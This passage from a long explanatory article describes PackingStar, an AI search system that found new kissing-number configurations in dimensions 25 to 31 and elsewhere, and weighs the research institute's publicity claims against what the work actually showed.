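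If 0 is also on the list and the first two vectors are perpendicular, the length test becomes a² + b² = 1, and only (−1, 0) and (0, −1) pass. The Filler ends up with four vectors in a square. Neighbouring vectors are 90° apart, and a new one would need a gap of at least 120°, so none can be added, although six vectors are possible in a different arrangement.

The Corrector can free the search by deleting two vectors, but only if they are opposite each other. The remaining pair is then also opposite, and every such pair is part of a hexagon, so the arrangement can grow to six vectors. If the Corrector deletes two neighbours instead, the remaining pair is still perpendicular and leads back to the square.

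Two opposite vectors lie on one line, so they can't serve as a core for the plane, and Ma and colleagues' 2025 length test would reject the next vector. To restart within the formulas, the Corrector would have to delete a third vector and let the Filler choose a new partner for the one left. Under the 2026 rules the Corrector can't do this, because it must always keep the core. The search then has to leave the square through the Filler's memory of earlier games.

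### How the Filler learns

The Filler, which is not a neural network, learns by keeping statistics on a tree. Each branch is a sequence of added rows, and each node represents the matrix those rows produce. A node stores only how often the search has passed through it and the total of the results that followed. The program rebuilds a node's matrix when needed by adding the same rows again.

At each node, the Filler gives every branch it has already opened the score

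Q/(N + 1) + τ√(log(P + 1)/(N + 1)),

where Q is the branch's total result, N is its number of visits, P is the number of visits to the node above it and τ sets how adventurous the search is. The first term is roughly the average final size of the matrix. The second is a bonus that shrinks as visits accumulate.

Most tree searches of this kind try every available move at least once. Here a single node may have so many legal rows that trying them all would keep the search from ever getting deeper. The Filler therefore treats all untried rows as one option with N and Q equal to zero. It samples one of these rows at random when that option scores at least as well as the best open branch.

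When the search reaches a leaf of the search tree, the Filler adds random legal rows until no more fit. A random completion can stop early by chance, so the program makes several from the same starting point and keeps the largest.

In the plane, if 0 is on the list of allowed cosines and one vector is in place, the second vector can have cosine −1/2, 0 or 1/2 with the first. Choosing 0 always leads to four vectors, which form a square, while choosing either of the other two always leads to six. After a few games, the averages make the Filler less likely to choose 0, without any help from the Corrector.

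That is easy with three branches, but in 24 dimensions many different sequences of rows lead to essentially the same situation, and learning about each one separately would waste most of the effort. The 2026 supplement describes grouping them by an algebraic label, which the program computes from the core when a matrix first reaches n independent vectors. The label uses p-adic invariants, quantities from number theory that classify tables of fractions like these.

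In the plane, for example, the perpendicular core has determinant 1 and the 60° core has determinant 3/4. Replacing one core of a rational configuration with another multiplies the determinant by the square of a fraction. The factor of 3 in 3/4 therefore appears for any two independent vectors of the hexagon, but never for two vectors of the square. One part of the label records this kind of factor.

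The program records the average and spread of final sizes for each label. If a label has come up often enough, and its sizes have a low average and little spread, the program abandons new branches with that label and assigns them the average. This saves time, but it could discard a rare excellent configuration that shares its label with many poor ones. Requiring a small spread reduces that risk but doesn't eliminate it.

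### How the Corrector learns

The Corrector is a neural network with 35.5 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Intern-S1-Pro, the Shanghai AI Laboratory's scientific model, has about 28,000 times as many. Nearly all the Corrector's parameters are in twelve attention layers, which let it compare each sphere with all the others.

For each sphere outside the core, the network receives a row of n numbers, the sphere's cosines with the core, and returns a probability of keeping that sphere. The program then uses these probabilities to decide at random, separately for each sphere, whether to keep or delete it. The order of the spheres has no geometric meaning, so Ma and colleagues designed the network to give each sphere the same probability regardless of row order.

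After a deletion, the Filler refills the matrix, and the Corrector's reward is proportional to the change in the number of rows. If the Corrector deletes ten spheres and the Filler then fits twelve, the change is +2. If only seven fit, the change is −3. Each episode has a fixed number of these rounds.

The network learns by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method. A second output predicts the reward from the current matrix. Training makes a round's deletions more likely if the round went better than predicted, and less likely if it went worse. PPO limits how far the probabilities can move in one update, so a few lucky rounds don't distort the network.

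The geometry provides an additional training signal. For each sphere, the program counts how often each cosine occurs in its row. It groups spheres with identical counts, then repeats the count within each group until no group splits further. Training pushes the network to represent spheres in the same group similarly, which gives it some information about the configuration's structure even when rewards are scarce.

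Both players are rewarded for increasing the final number of rows. In 2025 the researchers wrote this reward as the sum of the squared diagonal entries, which equals the number of rows because every diagonal entry is 1. The Filler's reward is the final size. The Corrector's rewards from each round add up to the final size minus the starting size, apart from a discount on later rewards. Neither player can gain at the other's expense, so "game-theoretic" describes the formal set-up rather than a contest.

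Kallal, Kan and Wang had already used the add-and-delete pattern in their 2016 simulated annealing. PackingStar adds a network that learns which vectors to remove and a tree that records which beginnings worked.

### Using the pieces again

The program also uses a finished matrix to start later games. It divides the matrix into the groups that the counting procedure finds and uses each group's smaller Gram matrix as a seed. The rank of this smaller matrix is the number of dimensions the group occupies, which may be lower than the number for the full matrix.

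The hexagon's six vectors stay in one group under this procedure, because each has cosine 1/2 with two others, −1/2 with two and −1 with one. If one vector is missing, the remaining five fall into three groups: the two beside the gap, the next two along, and the one opposite the gap. In a large configuration, such groups can reveal a regular structure that would be hard to see in a table with thousands of rows.

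The Filler can start from a seed matrix instead of an empty one, using the dimension and cosine lists that the researchers set for the new game. A piece found under one angle limit can therefore help under another. This is the technical basis for 王's statement that the method forms a path of transfer between dimensions. The method mainly transfers seed matrices. The supplement's procedure sets up a new Corrector for every game, so the network's training doesn't carry over from one problem to the next.

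### The test without the Corrector

Ma and colleagues tested the Corrector by running the system with and without it on nine tasks, some with the ordinary kissing condition and some with stricter angle limits. Without the Corrector, the system often improved quickly in the early episodes, but on all nine tasks it levelled off at smaller configurations than the full system did. The gap was especially large in 13 and 14 dimensions under the ordinary condition, in 18 dimensions with cosines of at most 1/3, and in 20 dimensions with cosines of at most 1/4.

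We would expect this pattern from the square in the plane. A program that only adds vectors progresses quickly until an early mistake blocks it, while one that also deletes them can repair some mistakes. The consistency over nine tasks is good evidence that deleting and refilling helps.

The evidence for the neural network is weaker. The test compared the full system with one that had no Corrector. A fairer comparison would have been with a program that deleted spheres at random, or with the falling probabilities of simulated annealing, since it would also escape many dead ends. Each full episode also includes several rounds of refilling that the reduced system lacks, so comparing by number of episodes gives the full system more computation. The test supports using a second player but doesn't show how much of its benefit comes from learning.

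### The computing effort

The search suits graphics processors (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. The program tests whether a column of cosines is legal by multiplying matrices, and it can test large batches together. In the distributed version, one server holds the tree and handles changes to it one at a time. Many workers play games in parallel, and a separate learner collects their results to update the Corrector.

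王 writes that the project ran tasks on about a thousand GPUs, using the team's own low-level routines and a reorganised flow of calculations. It also saved its state automatically at checkpoints. When a thousand chips run for days, some are likely to fail, and without checkpoints one failure could destroy the whole tree. The changes reportedly made the search several times faster and saved more than 100,000 GPU-hours.

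A saving of 100,000 GPU-hours equals a thousand GPUs running for just over four days. 王 doesn't give the project's total use or say what the saving is measured against. If the whole saving came from running three times as fast, the project would have used about 50,000 GPU-hours, but that is only a rough guess. The size of the saving does show that this was a large engineering project.

### Cosines or coordinates

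Ma and colleagues argue that working with cosines "eliminates numerical instability and computational inefficiency". For comparison, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve's search in 11 dimensions. Researchers asked AlphaEvolve for a fixed number of vectors, placed a sphere at distance 2 from the origin along each vector, and penalised overlaps.

Rounding can cause errors in such a search. Two touching spheres have a cosine of exactly 1/2, but a computer that rounds their coordinates may get 0.5000000001, which looks like a tiny overlap. PackingStar avoids this problem when its lists contain only fractions, because 1/2 is then one of a few permitted symbols.

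Cosines also stay the same when a configuration is rotated, while its coordinates change, so the search doesn't keep meeting rotated copies of the same arrangement. The Filler keeps adding vectors until none fit, whereas AlphaEvolve needed a target number in advance. Most importantly, a short list of cosines turns a continuous problem into a finite one, which a tree search can handle.

The charge of instability applies to the search, not to AlphaEvolve's result. *GigaEvo* (2025), which introduced an open-source system of the same general type, describes AlphaEvolve's formulation as using vectors with whole-number coordinates. The vectors all have the same length r, and any two endpoints must be at least r apart, which means the angle between the vectors is at least 60°. A computer can check both conditions exactly, so the 593 spheres are as certain as any rational configuration from PackingStar.

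The efficiency argument also needs qualifying, because a full Gram matrix is larger than a list of coordinates. For 496 vectors in 24 dimensions, the size PackingStar reached in its Leech lattice search, the matrix has about 246,000 entries and the list has about 12,000. PackingStar avoids this by relying on the first n columns, which determine the rest. But a vector's cosines with n fixed independent vectors are coordinates along tilted axes, and the length test converts them into ordinary coordinates. So the difference between the two systems has less to do with coordinates than with the short list of values.

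That list can also exclude good configurations. In 19, 20 and 21 dimensions, Cohn and Li found that their record arrangements contain the irrational cosine √(2/n), which never occurs among the Leech lattice's shortest vectors. A search limited to the Leech cosines would have missed all three. The same limit appears in PackingStar's results in 13 dimensions, where its best rational configuration has 1,146 spheres and the irrational record is 1,154. The looser setting, which only requires later cosines to be at most 1/2, helps a little, but the cosines with the core must still come from the list.

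Later work on PackingStar's configurations makes the limit easier to see. In 25 dimensions, PackingStar found a larger set S of Leech vectors but kept the 2011 method of tilting them, with a 25th coordinate of ±√(1/3). Takhanov and Yun (2026), in *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 25–31*, treated that height as a variable h. The two copies of one vector have cosine 1 − 2h², so they don't overlap if h is at least 1/2. Two new spheres, placed straight up and straight down in the 25th direction, have cosine h with the nearest tilted vectors, so they fit if h is at most 1/2. Both conditions hold only when h = 1/2. All the other pairs still fit at that height, and the total rises from 197,056 to 197,058.

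In dimensions 26 to 29, Takhanov and Yun used numerical optimisation. PackingStar's configurations there have two blocks, one of untouched Leech vectors and one of the tilted vectors and a few extra ones. No sphere in one block touches a sphere in the other, so the second block can turn slightly as a whole. They searched for a turn and a new vector together, and made room for two more spheres in each of dimensions 26, 27 and 28 and one more in 29. Such a turn changes the cosines between the blocks by small, irregular amounts, so PackingStar couldn't have made it with a short list of cosines. Takhanov and Yun also proved that their rounding errors were too small to hide an overlap, which answers the objection about instability. Their gains were tiny, though, and they needed PackingStar's sets to start from.

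In 11 dimensions, other AI agents later raised AlphaEvolve's bound of 593 to 604. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions*, report that these agents worked on a shared platform where they could inspect and build on each other's solutions. Yang and colleagues were presenting a competing system, but they fairly point out that all such searches, including those with Gram matrices, begin from a prescribed representation of the problem, while open-ended research also requires changing the representation when it stops working. PackingStar can change the vectors in its matrix and the seeds it starts from, but it cannot replace the matrix with another representation.

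## What PackingStar had found by February 2026

The kissing-number records that SAIS announced in February 2026 had been public since November 2025. The first version of Ma and colleagues' preprint contained new lower bounds in dimensions 25 to 31, a larger rational configuration in 13 dimensions, and thousands of new configurations in dimensions including 14. Its conclusion didn't mention generalised kissing numbers.

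Later revisions of the preprint added records for generalised kissing numbers, and by February it was in its third version. At least one of these records was probably public before the end of 2025, because Henry Cohn used a PackingStar construction of the same kind in a result dated that year. The seven main records had already been published when they received publicity in February.

### Dimensions 25 to 31

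Above 24 dimensions, PackingStar's configurations keep the construction with tilted Leech vectors that Cohn, Jiao and colleagues published in *Rigidity of spherical codes* (2011). In 25 dimensions, the total is the Leech lattice's 196,560 plus the size of S, the set of vectors to be tilted. The largest known S had 488 vectors. PackingStar found one with 496, which gives

196,560 + 496 = 197,056.

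The old bound was 197,048, so the gain is eight spheres, or about 0.004 percent.

In 26 dimensions there is a spare plane instead of a spare line. Six directions in this plane, 60° apart, point to the corners of a hexagon, and these corners form two triangles. Three tilted vectors replace each vector of S, one leaning towards each corner of the first triangle. The vectors of a second set, which has none in common with S, are replaced in the same way using the other triangle. Each replacement adds two spheres, so the two sets together add four times as many spheres as S has vectors. The 2016 bound was exactly 196,560 + 4 × 488 = 198,512.

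With 496 vectors in each set, the four copies add 1,984. There is also room for spheres whose vectors lie entirely in the spare plane. These are perpendicular to all the untouched Leech vectors, so only the tilted vectors can be too close. The cosine with a tilted vector is √(1/3) times the cosine of the angle between their directions in the plane, and it stays at or below 1/2 if that angle is at least 30°. Six directions lie midway between the corners of the hexagon, exactly 30° from the nearest corner. They form a second hexagon, which is the kissing configuration of the plane, and bring the total to

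196,560 + 1,984 + 6 = 198,550.

This doesn't work in 25 dimensions with the 2011 tilt. The only spare directions there are straight up and straight down, and a sphere placed in either direction would have a cosine of about 0.58 with the vectors tilted towards it.

In higher dimensions, the added spheres also form the best kissing configuration known for the spare dimensions, with 12 spheres for three spare dimensions, 24 for four, 40 for five and 72 for six.

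| Dimension | Bound from 2016 | PackingStar's bound | Gain | Copies of the set | Added spheres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 197,048 | 197,056 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 26 | 198,512 | 198,550 | 38 | 4 | 6 |
| 27 | 199,976 | 200,044 | 68 | 7 | 12 |
| 28 | 204,368 | 204,520 | 152 | 16 | 24 |
| 29 | 208,272 | 209,496 | 1,224 | 26 (24 in 2016) | 40 |
| 30 | 219,984 | 220,440 | 456 | 48 | 72 |
| 31 | 232,874 | over 238,000 | over 5,200 | | |

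Dimension 29 stands out because PackingStar's configuration also fits in more copies. The gain of 1,224 has three parts:

- The 24 copies already in use each grew by eight vectors, which adds 24 × 8 = 192.
- Two more copies of 496 vectors add 992.
- The five-dimensional kissing configuration adds 40.

So about four-fifths of the gain comes from using the spare dimensions better. The 2016 team had found 24 separate sets of 488 vectors each and had some left over. Using two more of them would already have added 976 spheres.

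The added spheres didn't depend on the larger sets either. In 26 dimensions, the second hexagon would also have fitted into the 2016 configuration, because its position depends only on the tilt angle. Across dimensions 25 to 30, PackingStar gained 1,946 spheres, of which 800 came from the larger sets, 992 from the two extra copies and 154 from the added configurations.

The largest gain came in 31 dimensions, where the bound rose by more than 2 percent. The 2016 team had 24 separate full-size sets. That was exactly enough for 30 dimensions, but 31 dimensions needed more, so the team made up the number with smaller sets. A method that could produce more large sets therefore had the most room to improve the bound in 31 dimensions.

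All these percentages are small, and the gain of eight in 25 dimensions is tiny. But PackingStar was improving on an intensive 2016 search of the same problem with the same Leech vectors, and the previous addition of eight vectors to S had taken five years. Nearly all the spheres come from the Leech lattice, so the size of S is a fairer measure of the search than the total number of spheres. By that measure, PackingStar improved the record by 1.6 percent, adding eight vectors, the same number as in 2016.

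### Thirteen dimensions

PackingStar found a configuration of 1,146 spheres in 13 dimensions. This is 16 more than Leech and Sloane's configuration, which had held the record for rational configurations since 1971. It is eight fewer than Zinoviev and Ericson's earlier configuration, which has irrational cosines, so the lower bound on K(13) remained 1,154.

The claim that PackingStar broke a 1971 record in 13 dimensions is therefore true only if the record is described as "rational", as Ma and colleagues did in their conclusion. Without that word, the claim wrongly implies that PackingStar improved the kissing number itself, rather than a record in a restricted category.

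The restricted category still has some mathematical interest. Zinoviev and Ericson adjusted the older arrangement to fit 24 more spheres. The new arrangement has 16 more spheres than the older one had before that adjustment. If a similar adjustment could add just nine spheres to the new arrangement, it would set a new overall record. That may not be possible, and by February nobody had shown that it was.

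### Records at wider angles

The remaining records are for generalised kissing numbers K(n, α). PackingStar improved two with α = 1/3, in 14 and 17 dimensions, and three with α = 1/4, in 12, 20 and 21 dimensions.

These problems describe parts of larger kissing configurations. Take one sphere P in an ordinary kissing configuration and look only at the spheres that touch it. Their vectors all have cosine 1/2 with the vector of P. Removing the component along P leaves vectors in one dimension fewer, and a cosine of 1/2 between two of them becomes

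(1/2 − 1/4) / (1 − 1/4) = 1/3.

Repeating the step with one of the remaining spheres turns 1/3 into 1/4. A configuration in 17 dimensions with α = 1/3 is a possible neighbourhood of one sphere in an 18-dimensional kissing configuration. A configuration in 20 dimensions with α = 1/4 describes the spheres that touch both of two spheres that touch each other in a 22-dimensional kissing configuration. A larger neighbourhood doesn't by itself raise K(18) or K(22), because the rest of the configuration has to fit around it.

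In 14 dimensions with α = 1/3, the number rose from 240 to 252. In 17 dimensions it rose from 546 to 578, a gain of about 6 percent. The preprint also describes a configuration of 352 vectors in 22 dimensions.

The 17-dimensional configuration is the easiest to understand, because 578 = 2 × 288 + 2. Mathematicians already knew an arrangement of 288 vectors in 16 dimensions. It consists of nine sets of 16 perpendicular axes, with a vector in both directions along each axis, which gives 9 × 32 vectors. The cosine of the angle between two vectors from different sets is always 1/4 or −1/4. Cohn, de Laat and Leijenhorst (2024) proved in *Optimality of spherical codes via exact semidefinite programming bounds* that this arrangement is universally optimal. Roughly, this means that if the points repel one another, the arrangement has the lowest possible energy for a very wide range of force laws.

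Two such sets fit together in 17 dimensions as layers above and below the equator of the sphere. Give every vector in the upper layer a 17th coordinate of 1/3 and every vector in the lower layer −1/3, and shrink the other coordinates so that the length is still 1. The two extra vectors go at the poles. The cosines are then as follows:

- Within a layer, the largest is 8/9 × 1/4 + 1/9 = 1/3.
- Between a pole and the layer nearest to it, the cosine is 1/3.
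- Between the layers, a pair with cosine c in 16 dimensions now has cosine 8/9 × c − 1/9. This is at most 1/3 as long as c is at most 1/2.

The last condition rules out using the same 288 vectors in both layers, since c would then be 1 for the two copies of a vector. Every vector in one layer must be at least 60° from every vector in the other. Suitable pairs of sets exist among the 4,320 shortest vectors of the Barnes–Wall lattice, which plays a role in 16 dimensions similar to the Leech lattice's in 24. Any two different vectors there are at least 60° apart, so two sets of 288 with no vector in common satisfy the condition.

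All three maximum cosines are exactly 1/3, so the parts are as close together as the limit allows. AlphaEvolve's extra sphere in 11 dimensions, by contrast, has no clear geometric structure. A mathematician can check the 578 vectors by hand once the two sets of 288 are given, and can see how to use the idea elsewhere.

Cohn did so within weeks. In 18 dimensions, Cohn modified a PackingStar construction to get 867 vectors with no cosine above 5/14, or about 0.357. That number is 3 × 288 + 3, and the angle fits three sets of 288 vectors, each tilted towards a different corner of an equilateral triangle in a plane perpendicular to the other 16 dimensions. If the part of each vector in that plane has squared length 1/7, the largest cosine is 6/7 × 1/4 + 1/7 = 5/14 within a set and 6/7 × 1/2 − 1/7 × 1/2 = 5/14 between sets. The other three vectors lie in the plane and point away from the corners.

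Cohn's 867 vectors don't set a record for the ordinary kissing number, but a specialist found the structure clear enough to change and reuse almost immediately. This may be better evidence of the AI's value to mathematicians than the totals above 24 dimensions.

### New configurations without a new record

Ma and colleagues also reported thousands of new configurations in 14 and other dimensions. None of them raised the bound in 14 dimensions, which stayed at Ganzhinov's 1,932. The researchers present the configurations as material for classifying structures and analysing their geometry.

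The row-by-row counts of cosines that help train the Corrector can also distinguish configurations. Rotating or reflecting a configuration doesn't change these counts, so two configurations with different counts can't be rotations or reflections of each other.

Thousands of different configurations can come from far fewer ideas. If an arrangement has twelve parts and each can sit in either of two positions without affecting the others, there are 4,096 combinations, though symmetry may make some of them equivalent. A third arrangement of 40 spheres in five dimensions was news, but for the new configurations in 14 dimensions, it would be more useful to know how many families they fall into, which can't be determined from a raw count.

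Some of the configurations are non-antipodal, meaning that at least one vector's opposite is missing, as in a triangle but not a hexagon. For a long time, good arrangements came mainly from the shortest vectors of lattices. Those vectors always form an antipodal configuration, because the opposite of a lattice vector is also in the lattice and has the same length, so a non-antipodal configuration can't come directly from them.

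The 26-dimensional construction is non-antipodal even though it starts from a lattice. Suppose S contains a vector x and its opposite. Both lean towards the same three corners of a triangle. The opposite of a tilted copy of x would have to lean away from one of those corners, towards a corner that belongs to the second set, but the configuration contains no such vector.

### Checking and listing

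Anyone with the list of 1,146 vectors for 13 dimensions can calculate the cosines of all 656,085 pairs and confirm that each is a fraction no larger than 1/2. Exact arithmetic also shows whether the vectors fit in 13 dimensions.

The check is even shorter in 25 dimensions. The argument from 2011 covers almost all of the roughly 19.4 billion pairs among the 197,056 spheres, so one only has to confirm that the 496 vectors of S belong to the Leech lattice and that none of their 122,760 pairs has a cosine above 1/4. In higher dimensions, one also checks that the separate sets share no vectors and that the added spheres fit.

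Other mathematicians have also relied on the results. Takhanov and Yun's proof in 25 dimensions would have failed if two vectors in PackingStar's configuration S had been too close, so their use of S is stronger confirmation than a news report or a citation.

Cohn keeps the standard lists in this field. *Table of spherical codes* (Cohn, 2024) collects the best known arrangements of up to 1,024 points in up to 32 dimensions. The current online list includes PackingStar's 252 vectors in 14 dimensions and 578 in 17, and credits Ma and colleagues for both. A listing is stronger evidence than an announcement alone. Each entry links to coordinates, and Cohn left out two records from a standard book on the subject, one because the construction gave 78 points instead of the book's 80, and the other because Cohn couldn't get it to work.

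The list also includes the best arrangement Cohn has found of 579 vectors in 17 dimensions. Its largest cosine is about 0.384, compared with 0.333 for 578 vectors, so adding one vector reduces the smallest angle from 70.5° to 67.4°. A drop this sharp usually means that the smaller arrangement is special, but Cohn marks the arrangement of 579 as needing more optimisation, so the drop may turn out smaller.

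The configurations above 24 dimensions are far too large for that list. They belong in Cohn's *Table of kissing number bounds* (2024), which covers dimensions 1 to 48. The archived edition dates from January 2024, 22 months before the preprint, so it can't confirm the seven new bounds. The best independent evidence for those bounds is the work of Takhanov and Yun.

### What remained unproved

None of these results establishes the exact value of a kissing number. In November 2025, Ma and colleagues acknowledged the limitation that PackingStar could not prove its new configurations optimal. A finished game shows only that the program's rules allow no further vector in that particular arrangement.

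The set of 496 vectors illustrates how much room is left. The search behind it used the cosines −1, −1/4, 0 and 1/4. If a set with only these cosines contains x but not −x, −x can be added, because its cosines with the other vectors are those of x with the signs reversed. The largest possible set therefore consists of opposite pairs, so it is enough to count one vector from each pair.

The linear programming method then gives an upper bound with the polynomial f(t) = t²(t² − 1/16), which is zero at 0, 1/4 and −1/4. In n dimensions its constant coefficient is 3/(n(n + 2)) − 1/(16n). Dividing f(1) = 15/16 by this coefficient gives exactly 144 in 16 dimensions, so a set with these cosines can have at most 144 pairs, or 288 vectors, and the known arrangement reaches this limit. In 24 dimensions the result is about 425.5, so the limit is 425 pairs, or 850 vectors. PackingStar's set has 496 vectors.

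The true maximum may be well below 850, particularly since the vectors must also belong to the Leech lattice. But this bound doesn't rule out an S with more than 496 vectors, and each extra vector would add a sphere in 25 dimensions. Even a proof that 496 is the maximum would leave K(25) open, because a better configuration might not use the Leech lattice.

The spheres in a configuration can also sometimes move together when none of them can move alone. Mathematicians call a configuration jammed if the only way to move it continuously, without overlaps, is to rotate it as a whole. Cohn and colleagues found in 2011 that the kissing configuration of the Coxeter–Todd lattice, in 12 dimensions, is not jammed, although no sphere in it can move while its neighbours stay fixed.

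PackingStar's configurations in dimensions 26 to 29 were not jammed either. Takhanov and Yun could make room for more spheres by rotating one block relative to the other.

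## July 2025 to February 2026: what the institute claimed

SAIS used the phrase "AI for Science 2.0" before the PackingStar preprint appeared, in the July 2025 launch text for its research platform, NovaInspire.

### The phrase

In that text, SAIS divided the use of AI in research into two eras. In the "1.0" era, a few scientists who also had engineering skills used AI as a tool. In the "2.0" era, AI is a "research partner" throughout a project.

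This contrast combines a claim about who can use AI with a claim about what AI does, and either could be true without the other. A biologist who can't program but gets a working simulation from a platform has gained access to a tool. A program that could plan and carry out a whole study would be a partner of sorts, even if only its own engineers could run it.

Two months earlier, SAIS and Fudan had defined the field in a white paper without dividing it into stages. Xu and colleagues wrote that AI innovation and scientific research promote each other and change the research paradigm. The launch text was instead about a scientist and a machine.

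SAIS counted its "2.0" from the arrival of AI, whereas the Chinese experts and officials who called AI the fourth or fifth paradigm of research were counting over the whole history of science.

Shanghai AI Laboratory had used a similar label, "AI4S 2.0", ten days before the PackingStar announcement. Version numbers are a common way to advertise software, so the laboratory and SAIS may well have chosen "2.0" independently.

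By August 2026 E Weinan, who chairs the academic committee of Beijing's AI for Science Institute, had another name for the change: the field's "second half". Chen (2026) reports in *AI for Science Shifts from Efficiency Boost to Systemic Reform of Research* that E used the phrase at a congress in Beijing to describe a move from building research tools to restructuring the whole research ecosystem. E and SAIS agree that the earlier stage was about tools. But a single record couldn't show that E's next stage had begun, because that stage is a change in how basic research is organised. SAIS's version is easier to claim, because an institute can offer one successful project as an example.

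### The February announcement

The PackingStar announcement came on February 14, 2026, according to *Kissing Number Breakthrough*, an article on the university recruitment site AcademicJobs. The news site Huanqiu had published 王's report by the next day. Peking University released a video on WeChat, and the South China Morning Post in Hong Kong covered the story on February 19.

February 14 was Valentine's Day, and some of the romantic language was probably a play on the date and the name of the kissing number problem. It shouldn't carry much weight as a theory of research. 王 began by describing people and AI keeping each other company on the way to unexplored parts of science, and called this an unprecedented romantic scene. Simon Wang (2026), in the online slides *Kissing Number & PackingStar*, translates a description of the work in the university's video as "a kind of romance between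 humans and machines", and gives the South China Morning Post's headline as "Romance between scientists and AI".

The central sentence in 王's report makes a more modest claim, that the work validated "a new type of human–machine collaborative research path". The report also describes a change in the methodology of this particular problem, but it does not use "2.0" or 范式 ("paradigm").

It is therefore uncertain whether SAIS itself applied the "2.0" label to PackingStar in February. No statement from the institute, Fudan or Peking University that does so has been found, though the universities' news archives may contain one. The newspaper's claim is similar to the half of the July text about partnership, so it can be judged on its content either way.

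SAIS's chair, Wu Libo, said in 王's report that the institute uses an open platform to break scientific goals into parts, and engineering to offset the uncertainty of exploration. Its vice-dean, Cheng Yuan, said in the video, in Simon Wang's translation, "If we can search faster, we are effectively smarter." In this publicity, both leaders credited engineering and computing power, and neither spoke of AI contributing ideas, as one would expect a partner to do.

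Cheng has a point, since a fast search through billions of candidate moves may reach arrangements that a slow one never would, but the same standard would make any faster computer a better partner.

### A platform in 2025, a specialised system in 2026

In July 2025, SAIS used "2.0" to describe a platform for scientists without engineering skills. PackingStar's developers had ample engineering skills. They wrote the code themselves and, in the preprint, thanked colleagues for help with optimising the program, setting up the computing cluster and coordinating GPUs. In terms of access, this matches SAIS's own description of the "1.0" era.

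The project is probably also older than the NovaInspire platform, which came out in late July. Ma Chengdong, one of the project's leaders, said in the video that the program's failure to reproduce the known configuration of 1,932 spheres in 14 dimensions had haunted the team "for over half a year". According to Simon Wang, they solved the problem by adding the Corrector, which was already part of the system in the November 2025 preprint. The work must therefore have begun by about May.

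王 describes the NovaInspire platform taking in PackingStar's key operators (its low-level calculating routines) and methods. Wu's remark about an open platform could suggest the reverse, that NovaInspire helped to produce the records, but the preprint's acknowledgements don't mention NovaInspire. If scientists elsewhere now use these routines through the platform, that would support the July claim about access, but the newspaper names no such user.

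Outsiders can at least examine PackingStar's files on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Simon Wang, who has no advanced background in mathematics, had an AI assistant read the preprint, the video transcript and the code, and make eight charts from the raw data. This use of AI is arguably closer to the July idea than PackingStar is, because it let a non-specialist work with material that would otherwise have been too difficult.

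王 describes the partnership as a routine in which people set the limits of the problem, the AI searches, and people check and interpret what it finds. The AI does only one of these three steps, so it does not take part throughout a project.

Two weeks later, SAIS was again calling a general product a partner. Jiang describes the institute's March 1 launch of the Dasheng agent as the unveiling of a "super" research partner. Dasheng is part of NovaInspire, according to the Shanghai government, and the phrase was first used for that platform.

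### Records in thirteen dimensions

王 lists 13 dimensions in which PackingStar broke records for kissing numbers and generalised kissing numbers. The list mixes several kinds of record and doesn't show that the bound on the ordinary kissing number had changed in only seven of the 13 dimensions.

| Dimensions in the list | What PackingStar improved |
|---|---|
| 25 to 31 | Lower bound on the kissing number |
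| 14, 17 | Lower bound with cosines of at most 1/3 |
| 12, 20, 21 | Lower bound with cosines of at most 1/4 |
| 13 | Largest known rational configuration |

Dimension 13 doesn't belong in either of the newspaper's two categories, because the record there was only for rational configurations.

The result in 12 dimensions got little attention because the gain was small, from 79 vectors to 81. But Simon Wang's charts show that there are only three different angles between the 81 vectors, and that each vector touches exactly 36 others. This regularity may interest mathematicians more than the two extra vectors.

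The newspaper also called an advance across so many dimensions extremely rare in the problem's three-hundred-year history. That claim is hard to defend for the ordinary kissing number, because the papers of 2011 and 2016 each raised the bounds in the same seven dimensions, 25 to 31, and a 1998 construction from binary codes set records in dimensions between 32 and 128. It is more unusual for a single program to set records under three different angle limits, as PackingStar did.

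### Seven advances in fifty years

The figure of seven substantive advances in fifty years is roughly right for new lower bounds in dimensions up to 31, but 王 applied it to the whole field, where it is too low. A count of those bounds leaves out the 1979 proofs that settled dimensions 8 and 24 and Oleg Musin's 2003 proof for dimension 4, which together cover half of the six dimensions where the answer is known. It also leaves out the 1998 records and the stronger method for upper bounds that Christine Bachoc and Frank Vallentin published in 2008.

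The team itself seems to have cited the number. Simon Wang, drawing partly on the university's video, writes of "about 7 advances, each using a completely different mathematical method". The newspaper similarly describes the methods as hard to reuse.

The history above 24 dimensions contradicts this, because the 2016 team and PackingStar both reused the 2011 construction. Another example is in 19 dimensions, where Cohn and Li note that a researcher named Ho has since raised their bound from 11,692 to 11,948 by combining their techniques with a better error-correcting code.

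王 also described high-dimensional research on the problem as a no-man's land. Mikhail Ganzhinov, who set the 2022 records, however, called those results part of a broader wave of recent developments, according to *Researcher cracks new ‘kissing number’ bounds*, an article from the Finnish computing research institute HIIT. The field was small, but researchers were making progress in it.

### The "first systematic breakthrough"

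The largest claim in 王's report is that PackingStar is AI's first systematic breakthrough in high-dimensional combinatorial geometry and coding theory. This claim probably came from the researchers, because a pre-June 2026 version of their preprint has a nearly identical sentence. In that version, they also wrote that AlphaEvolve had shown AI could "optimize" geometry and PackingStar showed it could "create" it.

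AlphaEvolve had already set a record in 11 dimensions, so the claim that PackingStar was first depends on the word "systematic". If the word means one method that works in many dimensions, PackingStar qualifies and AlphaEvolve, which added one sphere in one dimension, doesn't. But the 2016 program had also improved the records in seven dimensions with one method, simulated annealing, which few people would call AI today. So PackingStar was first only in being both AI and systematic.

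The newspaper's complaint that AlphaEvolve's method is hard to generalise needs a similar qualification. The researchers' reason was that good arrangements in other dimensions may not have the slack they think AlphaEvolve used. PackingStar is more general across dimensions, but it handles only vectors with restricted angles, while AlphaEvolve is a general coding agent that can work on many kinds of problem.

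The mention of coding theory is correct in a narrow sense, because a kissing configuration is a spherical code. Cohn and Li describe a spherical code as a set of points on a sphere with a minimum angle between them, which is 60° in this case. The announced records concern codes of this kind and include no new error-correcting code for a phone or a satellite.

The case for "create" is better than the case for "first". The 2016 team could see no structure in its sets of 488 Leech vectors. PackingStar's set of 496 has a clear one, which AcademicJobs mentions in passing. It consists of a cross of 24 perpendicular axes, with a vector in both directions along each, and 28 smaller frames of eight perpendicular axes each:

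24 × 2 + 28 × 8 × 2 = 48 + 448 = 496.

The recruitment site also says this structure hints that the arrangement is optimal. That is reasonable, since good arrangements are often very regular, but the linear programming bound for sets with the same cosines still allows up to 850 vectors.

### Materials and drugs

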